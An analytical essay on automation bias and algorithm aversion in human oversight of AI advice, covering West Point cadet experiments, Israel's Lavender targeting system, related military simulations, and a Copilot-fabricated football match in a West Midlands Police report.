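Kahn and colleagues recruited the cadets from an introductory course in international relations. The comparison group was everyone in the 2022 sample who was 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22. The cadets had more background in AI, scoring 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the index, against 0.25 for the public. They were more enthusiastic about the benefits of AI but more sceptical of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed.

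The main comparison uses only AI advice in the easier rounds.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted estimates in the last row are about twice as high as the raw percentages because they count only trials in which the advice was wrong. The raw figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. As a rough check, if half the trials had wrong advice, the public followed it in 143 of 796 cases, or 18.0 percent, and the cadets in 20 of 258, or 7.8 percent. The change of denominator therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for sex, age, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, but this barely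 changed the estimates.

The higher figures are the right ones for estimating how many of a system's errors will get past its users. In the earlier illustration, people with the public's acceptance rate let through 3.6 of a tool's 20 errors. At the cadets' rate, they would let through about 1.7. That is a worthwhile improvement, but an army would lose all of it by showing the same officers three times as many outputs.

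The cadets' result rests on only 20 errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent, and the public's is 15.0 to 21.3 percent. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. In the regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 percent lower than the public's, though a reduction of 20 or 80 percent would also be roughly compatible with the data.

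### Whether people really rejected correct advice

Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less prone to algorithm aversion than the public. They found almost no difference between the two groups, and concluded that whatever protects cadets from accepting bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. They also found that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

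The 45.1 and 44.4 percent figures have the same denominator problem. If half the trials had correct advice, both groups "rejected" it about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. More likely, the figures include trials in which the participant was already right and the advice agreed, so there was nothing to switch.

Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the reported totals suggest that they also included trials in which it agreed. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice of any kind. The reported number is 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the reported number is 1,592. The described selection should have made both totals far smaller. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, read that the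 algorithm agreed and kept the answer would therefore seem to count as a case of algorithm aversion.

Equal percentages could then obscure a real difference, because the cadets probably started with more right answers. During practice, they had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, and the public 52 percent. If those scores carried over to the easy rounds, cadets who started with a wrong answer kept it despite correct advice about half the time, and the public about four times in five. These estimates are uncertain because the time limit may have lowered first-answer accuracy, and a small change in the assumed accuracy changes them considerably. They still cast doubt on the conclusion that cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. The finding that people erred more towards rejection than acceptance is better supported, because on the same assumptions both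 groups still kept wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of an experiment with Israeli military personnel that also found more aversion than automation bias.

Even a true rejection of the AI's advice may reflect confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues suggest that later studies measure trust before and after the advice to separate the two. The 2022 survey gives some support to the confidence explanation. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Those with perfect scores had a decent reason to keep their answers, since they did not know the AI's track record.

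### Two sets of switching rates

Kahn and colleagues report two different sets of figures for how often each group changed its answer. The rates are 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for cadets in their summary tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 percent in the text.

The summary tables appear to cover every round, easy or hard, in which a participant received advice from AI or an analyst, since the number of observations matches the number of such rounds. They count any final answer that differed from the first as a switch. The switching rates in the text are about half as large, so they probably count only some switches, perhaps those that followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds. This is a guess, because Kahn and colleagues define a switch the same way throughout. The difference doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since the cadets switched about 60 percent as often as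 the public on either set of figures.

Only the lower set has a breakdown by type of advice:

| Advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| From a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| From an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The public hardly distinguished between advisers described as well tested and those described as still in testing, while cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested ones. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning that cadets fit their expectations to a system's real accuracy. This would be a good habit where such descriptions are honest, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets were responding to a label. How safe it is for an officer to do the same in the field depends on the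 quality of the testing behind the label.

### Whether military education explains the gap

The case for education is that all cadets, including those studying English and political science, take courses in warfighting and learn the basics of AI. The academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat within a few years, which gives them a motive to learn where the systems fail. Kahn and colleagues think this training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but they say they cannot prove it and that the causal mechanism is outside the scope of their study.

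The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is a stronger claim than Horowitz made in his interview with the outlet. He said the study "suggests" training "could be effective", and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military at present. Participants received no training as part of the study. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give a course to some randomly chosen cadets and not to others, then test both groups on the same aircraft.

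The breakdown by adviser fits poorly with the idea that AI education made the difference. Cadets switched 54 percent as often as the public on advice from an algorithm and 55 percent as often on advice from a human analyst. If lessons about AI had made cadets wary of algorithms, the gap should have been wider for the algorithm than for the analyst. Cadets seem to have been less likely to change their minds whoever advised them.

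The cadets' greater background in AI doesn't clearly explain the result either. In the regression, it had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. This is weak evidence, because Kahn and colleagues tested for a steady rise or fall, which could miss an effect that rises and then falls. They argue that cadets start further along the 2022 curve, towards good calibration. But the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the fitted equation peaks, so the equation would predict more switching from them than from the public. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, which would put cadets on the downward slope. Since the cadets could be either at the peak or past it, the curve doesn't explain much about why they did better.

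General military training could still explain the gap. Cadets practise making decisions under pressure, and may learn to keep a judgement unless they have a good reason to change it. But they were also much better at the task from the start. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. Some may not have been trying very hard. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. However, five rounds with two possible answers give only a rough measure of skill and an even rougher one of attention, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the difference in skill and attention between the groups.

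Selection could account for some of the rest. West Point admits a small and unusual group, and only 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. Kahn and colleagues point out that the course is compulsory for every cadet, so the cadets they invited were a cross-section of the academy. Those who finished may not have been, since volunteers may be more careful than their classmates. The comparison group also came from nine countries, and the adjusted estimates don't control for nationality.

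The three years between the surveys are a further difficulty, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the cadets had much more chance to see a machine make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft was no easier in 2025, and that it is unclear whether AI had changed much for the average person. They add that people who had learned a little more would still be at an early point on the Dunning-Kruger curve. The task is indeed the same, but people's willingness to believe a machine could have changed in that time. The comparison group is also not average, because students and recent graduates have probably taken up chatbots faster than most people. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the newer tools.

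The results for human advice are better evidence against the objection. Three years of exposure to chatbots shouldn't make people more sceptical of human analysts, but the gap was just as large when the advice came from an analyst. And if the public was on the rising part of the curve, a little more knowledge would have made people switch more often, so comparing the two groups in the same year might have shown a larger gap.

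The experiment measured only commission errors, which limits what the result means for real systems. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment could not test whether people fail to act when an alert is missing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this and leave omission errors to future research. A cadet who is good at rejecting a false "enemy" label might still overlook an aircraft that the software never flagged.

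The experiments also did not use a language model. The advice was one word and a line about testing, although Defense One describes the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". A chatbot would usually give reasons, and a fluent explanation could persuade someone who would have rejected the single word. It could also help by giving the reader a specific claim to check. Horowitz and Kahn list other military tasks as a subject for later studies. Until those are done, the cadets' 8.3 percent is a poor guide to how often an officer would accept an invented detail in an intelligence summary.

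Conditions in the field are also harsher than in the cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that leaders who receive information at great speed fall into "accept-and-forget thinking" and move on without checking. This is an argument about battle rather than a measurement, so it doesn't contradict the cadets' results, but tired officers reviewing hundreds of outputs may well do worse than students reviewing ten. In their 2024 report on human oversight, Kahn and colleagues also warned that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They recommended better design and processes as well as training.

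The effect of training depends largely on its content. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues recognise the same danger in present systems: if an army's procedures require its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision, and an officer who is good at spotting bad advice may have no authority to reject it.

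## Israeli targeting recommendations and an experiment with a replica tool

Israeli intelligence officers have described procedures of this kind in the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six of them for *‘Lavender’*, an article for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. They said that in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to list up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and asked officers to treat its output much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, although the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The army rejects the officers' account, which also fits poorly with two experiments published in 2026. In both, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when a machine recommended it than when a human did.

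### How the officers say Lavender worked

Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad so that it could find people with the same characteristics. It used surveillance data to rate almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people about Israel's military AI, reports that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address or phone number. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, and the air force usually bombed him there at night.

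At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. A senior officer called B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, and that it doesn't take long to tell whether a voice is male.

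The 20 seconds B. described covered only the identity check in his own work. He said that permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Many accounts, including +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, instead give 20 seconds as the time an officer took to approve a strike. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender, or from a related system called the Gospel, took from three minutes to five hours. B.'s account and the Post's could both be true, since RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures probably differed between sectors and commanders.

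B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones. A militant would give his phone to a son or brother, and the army would then bomb the new owner in his home. These errors came from stale data, because the phone had once belonged to the militant. Lavender also misclassified people. It sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because they communicated in similar ways to militants, and it marked people who happened to have a militant's name and nickname. Checking that the target was male would let through every wrongly marked man, whereas members of the public in the aircraft experiment accepted about 18 percent of wrong advice.

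Some errors may have come from the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that they applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A system trained on such examples will tend to pick out other people who communicate like civil servants. It could reproduce its training labels perfectly and still wrongly identify people as fighters.

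### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced that harm and made targeting more accurate.

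The claim that the army does not use AI to make such predictions is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Washington Post.

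The claim about verification is harder to judge. The army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. The officers are anonymous, and the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. But not all of the officers were critics of the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source thought checking junior militants was not worth the time.

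### What a 10 percent error rate would mean

If the sample's error rate applied to the whole list, the number of people wrongly marked would be:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The other 33,300 would be correct, which is a precision of 90 percent. To reach that precision in a population of 2.3 million, Lavender could wrongly flag no more than about 0.16 percent of the people who were not militants. Because of the base-rate problem, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate would add about 2,300 wrong names.

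The sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it contained 300 names, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or from 2,400 to 5,000 people.

The threshold is a bigger source of uncertainty, because none of the sources said which one the sample used. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days when officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, who were presumably less likely to be militants. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the sample came from a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 percent were wrong, and that the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 30 percent were wrong. The full list would then contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent.

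It's also unclear what counted as a correct name. Staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. The IDF's statement defines a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group or someone who directly takes part in hostilities, and many people who worked for Hamas were neither. More than 10 percent of the people named may therefore not have been lawful targets. The staff presumably compared the names with the army's intelligence files, so they would have missed any mistake that was also in those files.

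Nobody has published how many of the people on the list the army attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. A strike could also be mistaken when the name was correct. Abraham reports that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not there, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

Misidentification may account for only a small part of the civilian deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. Even perfect accuracy would not have changed that rule. If Lavender marked ten men as junior militants, about one would be misidentified, but the rule would permit 150 to 200 civilian deaths in the ten strikes. These figures are maximums, not averages, and B. said the limit fell to five for a time.

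### The thresholds and rules that commanders chose

Later reporting has put more emphasis on human decisions. Legal and technical experts told +972 Magazine that the deaths resulted from human choices, including lowering the standards for who could be a target and allowing more civilian casualties. In a 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock points out that Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many people become targets.

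Ynet, an Israeli news site, summarises a New York Times investigation into the limits on civilian deaths. In earlier operations, officers approved most strikes only when they expected no civilian casualties, and they rarely accepted ten or more. After 7 October, orders allowed them to risk up to 20 civilian casualties. A senior officer told the Times that the military had believed Israel faced an existential threat.

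The Washington Post reports that at the start of the war, the army also began requiring only one piece of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

The same soldier described a crude method for estimating how many people remained in an area. His unit counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and divided by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. But if half of the people still there had no working phone, perhaps because they were children, a result of 25 percent would mean that 50 percent remained. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty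 data and inexact approximations.

Officers could make similar mistakes without Lavender. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimonies that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. One veteran said that the army brought in reservists with no intelligence experience, who marked anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook as a target. He said that some of those people were Hamas members, but only some were fighters.

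Software matters here mainly because it is fast. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" then generated 100 a day. If both were wrong 10 percent of the time, there would be five wrong targets a year without the software and ten a day with it. To keep the number of errors the same, the software would need an error rate several hundred times lower than the analysts'.

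### The "Black Box Warfare" experiments

The officers' accounts seem to describe automation bias on a very large scale. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, warns against assuming that people normally respond to such tools this way. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers often assert, without testing the claim, that officers will defer to AI, and overlook research showing that people can be reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

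He tested it with Michael Gross, a political scientist, and Ryan Shandler, a cybersecurity researcher, and they reported the results in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a detailed replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read simulated scenarios and judged intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts about a possible target. The researchers then compared how willing the two groups were to approve a strike. The scenarios also varied in how much a strike would probably harm civilians.

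Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, and the gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high. Shereshevsky reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Neither his essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap, so it is hard to say how many decisions it would change in practice.

The researchers call this result algorithm aversion, but the machine's advice was not known to be correct. A participant who rejected its recommendation to bomb a crowded building may have made the better decision. The lack of automation bias means only that people did not trust the machine more than they trusted human analysts. They could still have trusted both too much.

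For example, suppose officers approve 80 percent of targets from human analysts and 70 percent from software, and are no better than chance at telling right targets from wrong ones. They are averse to the software, but if it sent them a list with 3,700 wrong names, they would still approve 2,590 of them. The experiments could therefore be right about how people respond to AI and still give little reassurance about a system like Lavender.

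### What explanations changed

The researchers also tested whether more information about a recommendation changed how people responded to it. According to Shereshevsky, more detail eliminated the gap between the AI and human groups. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, "explainable AI" features only reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wrote that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If so, the researchers inferred the effect of the extra detail by comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed.

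This result concerns whether participants accepted the recommendations. Neither account reports that participants became better at spotting wrong ones, which the researchers could measure only by including some recommendations they knew to be wrong. "More thoughtful" evaluations might improve detection, but someone can also think carefully about a convincing explanation and reach the wrong conclusion.

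The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong:

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 630 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 90% |
| Explanation raises acceptance only | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 90% |
| Explanation improves detection | 720 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 96% |

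Officers approve more of the tool's recommendations in both the second and third rows, so a smaller gap between AI and human advice would be consistent with either case. In the second row, the explanation leads officers to approve ten more wrong targets.

Whether an explanation helps people detect errors probably depends on what it contains. Telling an officer that a man scored highly because his phone contacted several militants makes the recommendation more persuasive but does not reveal that the phone has changed hands. If the officer can also see that the contact took place two years ago and that a different voice now answers the phone, he has a reason to reject the target. He also needs enough time to read this information and permission to act on it.

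### The Australian simulation

The experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, did include wrong advice. In 2024 they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. They aimed with a mouse, clicked to shoot, and were ordered to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

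In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman walked past the patrol with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software draws on a screen. Shooting was the right decision only if the person posed a real threat.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly. What the person was holding mattered much more, at least in the cabin clips. With higher-resolution footage, the fitted equation for those clips was roughly:

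log odds of a correct decision = 0.84 − 1.72 × device

Here device is −1 for a rifle and +1 for a camera, with clothing and labels held at their averages. Dobos and colleagues do not convert their estimates into percentages, but if this is a standard logistic model, they imply the following rates of correct decisions:

| Clip | Higher resolution | Lower resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin, rifle | 93% | 82% |
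| Cabin, camera | 29% | 14% |
| Passer-by, gun | 96% | 98% |
| Passer-by, phone | 94% | 87% |

On these figures, participants shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten, even in the clearer footage. A correct label could have warned them that the person was unarmed, but it made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants were confident in what they could see. If so, their confidence was misplaced in these clips, and paying more attention to the software might have saved a civilian. Participants may instead have taken the person's approach as hostile whatever the person was holding, in which case a label would not have helped. In the clips with a passer-by, participants were usually right, so there were few mistakes for the labels to correct.

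The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the clearer cabin footage, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but given the margin of error, a correct label could have changed a 50 percent chance of a correct decision to anything from about 40 to 60 percent. Dobos and colleagues had also told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. They do not claim that such tools will have no effect in combat.

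### Why the reports and the experiments differ

The simplest explanation is that the participants could choose how far to trust the software, while the officers in Gaza often could not. An officer told to adopt a list may approve a name he doubts. Commanders had also set how many civilians he could kill to hit a junior militant, and expected harm to civilians made participants in the Israeli experiments more cautious about AI than any other factor did. If the reports are accurate, the army's rules had removed much of the judgement that the experiments measured.

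Some commanders also didn't know when they were relying on AI. A former official told the Washington Post that daily intelligence reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, and that even the report's author may not have known. People can't be more sceptical of a machine's advice if they don't know its source. The experiments, by contrast, depended on a difference between human and machine sources.

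The tasks also differed, because the Australian trainees could see the person they might shoot and compare the label with their own observations. An officer checking a Lavender target had a name, a score and perhaps a voice recording. He could have looked for more evidence, but that would have taken far longer. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours. At five hours each, they would take 185,000 hours. According to the Washington Post, 300 soldiers staffed the army's targeting centre, and that work would occupy all of them for about 77 eight-hour days. The officers were under pressure to deliver new targets every day, and B. said that his superiors shouted at them for more.

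Practice may have made the officers less careful. B. said they checked more thoroughly at first and stopped doing so after finding that Lavender was usually right. A short experiment gives people little chance to develop this habit. Participants also know researchers are recording their answers, which may make them more cautious. No one dies if they choose wrongly. B. and his colleagues had all lost people on 7 October. He said the machine "did it coldly", and that this made the work easier.

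The testimony has its own biases. Officers who speak to journalists may have seen worse practices than their colleagues, or been more troubled by them, and most of what they describe happened in the first weeks of the war. The experiments included far more people and compared AI with human advice under controlled conditions, so they are better evidence of how military personnel respond when they are free to judge a recommendation. For what can happen under orders and a quota, the testimony is more useful, though it can't show how common this was.

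Shereshevsky describes the Israeli study as a single study with clear limitations. He also thinks speed may be a greater danger than misplaced trust, because an army that can find far more lawful targets may attack many more of them. He leaves open whether Israel would have caused much less destruction without these tools.

A more realistic test would give analysts hundreds of recommendations over several shifts, with a daily quota and a few planted errors, such as a militant's phone that now belongs to his brother. Researchers could give only some analysts explanations or extra time, then count how many of the planted errors each group approved.

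## Fabricated details in two intelligence reports

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham a report about supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It cited a match that the club had never played. The chief constable later attributed the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The following spring, according to CNN, American military aircraft took off for an operation against a Chinese ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as components for nuclear weapons. In both cases, decision-makers read the false claim in an official document and apparently didn't know that AI had supplied it.

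Inspectors and MPs examined the police case in detail and found that the police had exaggerated the danger from the fans, partly with AI-generated claims. The invented match appeared too late to have caused the original decision to ban the fans. The ship story relies on four unnamed sources. If they are right, officials found the error just in time, but that is little evidence of how well the military normally checks such reports.

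### How the match got into the police report

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in a Europa League football match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council could exclude away fans on the advice of a safety advisory group, in which police, council staff and others discuss the risks of an event. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), by Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary for England and Wales, examines what the police told this group. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds findings from confidential police evidence.

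The police had real grounds for concern. In early September, they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. They still planned for away fans to attend until they looked into Maccabi's November 2024 visit to Amsterdam, where there was violence around a match against Ajax.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October | An officer discusses Amsterdam with Dutch commanders by video. He later turns his handwritten notes into an email and disposes of them |
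| 7 October | The police brief the advisory group orally. Cooke found only one discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 October | The gold commander, who sets the police strategy, writes to the group's chair. The letter contains false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The police give another oral briefing, without those claims, and the group advises excluding all away fans |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider. A written report by the silver commander, who plans the tactics, repeats the false claims and adds the match |
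| 6 November | The match goes ahead without Maccabi fans |

According to the written report, Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, in the Europa Conference League group stage. The exact date and competition could have made readers think someone had looked the match up. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the error in a minute or two.

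Cooke singled out eight errors in the report:

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the disorder | Dutch commanders said 1,200. Police records of their briefing said about 2,000 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
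| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder in Muslim residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
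| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

Cooke linked only the match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it understood that an AI search had supplied part of the letter of 10 October. It did not publish the query or list the claims that came from it, so the public can't tell how many of the eight errors came from software. People may have made at least one of the errors without it. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had given the police the figure of 5,000 officers as the number deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. Somebody seems to have applied the figure to Amsterdam, and the chief constable later called it a "professional assumption".

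Without the query, it's also hard to be sure what kind of error Copilot made. The match looks like a fabrication, but Copilot might have garbled a real web page. It could have taken the false claims about Amsterdam from existing online posts. Those would still be factual errors, but stopping Copilot from inventing things would not have prevented them.

### Who could have caught the errors

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated such claims. Cooke found that some of the report's material never passed through that structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The silver commander wrote it with approval from the most senior level of the force.

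The force's officers had already reviewed the official Dutch reports, which confirmed that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. Anyone who compared the draft with those reports could have seen that it described a victim as a group of attackers. The UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, reviewed the force's intelligence and decision-making at the force's request, but its review is dated 21 October, two days before the document that included the match.

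The advisory group had asked for reliable information. The Home Affairs Committee acknowledged that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess the police, but thought they should have challenged the claims, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, didn't challenge the claims effectively either. On 1 December he told the committee that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence.

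### What Parliament first heard

Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the match had come from "social media scraping", not from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and had established that the match came from a Google search. A Google search wouldn't have ruled out AI, because Google often puts an AI-written summary above its results. He also told Cooke that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it a hallucination.

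Guildford then wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise. The JC's *West Midlands Police apologise for using AI in dodgy dossier* quotes his explanation that he and Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara had believed the earlier account "up until Friday afternoon". He dated the letter Monday 12 January, so he presumably meant 9 January, 11 weeks after the police wrote the report.

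The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it intentionally. It saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told Guildford or O'Hara about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised Guildford for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" because he had still not found out five weeks after MPs asked him about AI.

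Nobody, including the head of the organisation that wrote it, could tell from the report where its information came from. If a note beside the sentence about West Ham had given the tool and the query, the committee would have had an answer to its question in December. Without that note, the committee could get the answer only if someone who knew about the search was willing to disclose it.

### How much the false claims influenced the ban

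The MP Valerie Vaz writes in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* that false information from Copilot contributed to the decision. If she means the decision on 16 October, the fabricated match can't have contributed, because it first appeared in writing a week later. It could have helped to keep the ban in place on 24 October, when the chair had promised to consider the matter afresh. Even then it was a poor argument for a ban, since the sentence Cooke quotes says only that Maccabi had played in Britain.

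The claims about Amsterdam probably mattered more. The letter of 10 October, partly based on an AI search, reached the chair six days before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police's view of Amsterdam tipped them towards a ban. Officers did not repeat the letter's false claims on 16 October, but Cooke pointed out that the two commanders would have had those claims in mind when they decided what to recommend.

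Other evidence suggests that the police were moving towards a ban anyway. On 8 October, the gold commander recommended that the advisory group review whether away fans should attend. The same day, the UK Football Policing Unit told the Home Office that the group was already assuming they would not. Dutch police had told the force, accurately, that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, though they later explained that the reason was violence by both fans and locals. The ban might well have happened without Copilot, but nobody has published the date of the query about Amsterdam, so the officers could have read the answer before 8 October.

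Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, had influenced the content and strength of the police advice. His list of errors supports this. Apart from the match, all seven made the disorder look worse or put more of the blame on the fans. If each error had been independent and equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all seven would count against the fans would be:

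(1/2)⁷ = 1/128

The real odds are less striking, because several of the claims describe the same group of fans and Cooke was giving examples rather than a random sample. Still, careless copying would probably have produced a few errors in the fans' favour. The officers may have kept the claims that suited their case or asked Copilot a leading question.

"Automation bias" therefore describes only part of what went wrong. The officers accepted Copilot's output without checking it, but they were just as careless with the Paris figure and other evidence that came from people. They might have checked the output more carefully if it had made Maccabi's fans sound harmless.

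The timing of the written report made this worse. The chair asked for it after the group had advised a ban and the public had criticised the advice. Cooke found that the report contained much more material than the oral briefings. An officer who has to justify a decision already made needs supporting details, and a chatbot can supply them in seconds.

### Responsibility and reforms

It's difficult to say who was responsible for acting on the false claims, because the police could say they had only given advice and the group could say it had only trusted them. In the Commons statement printed in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said the council took the decision on the group's advice, which followed the force's recommendation. She told Vaz that the recommendation was ultimately the chief constable's. Foster had emphasised that the group, not the police,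 made the decision.

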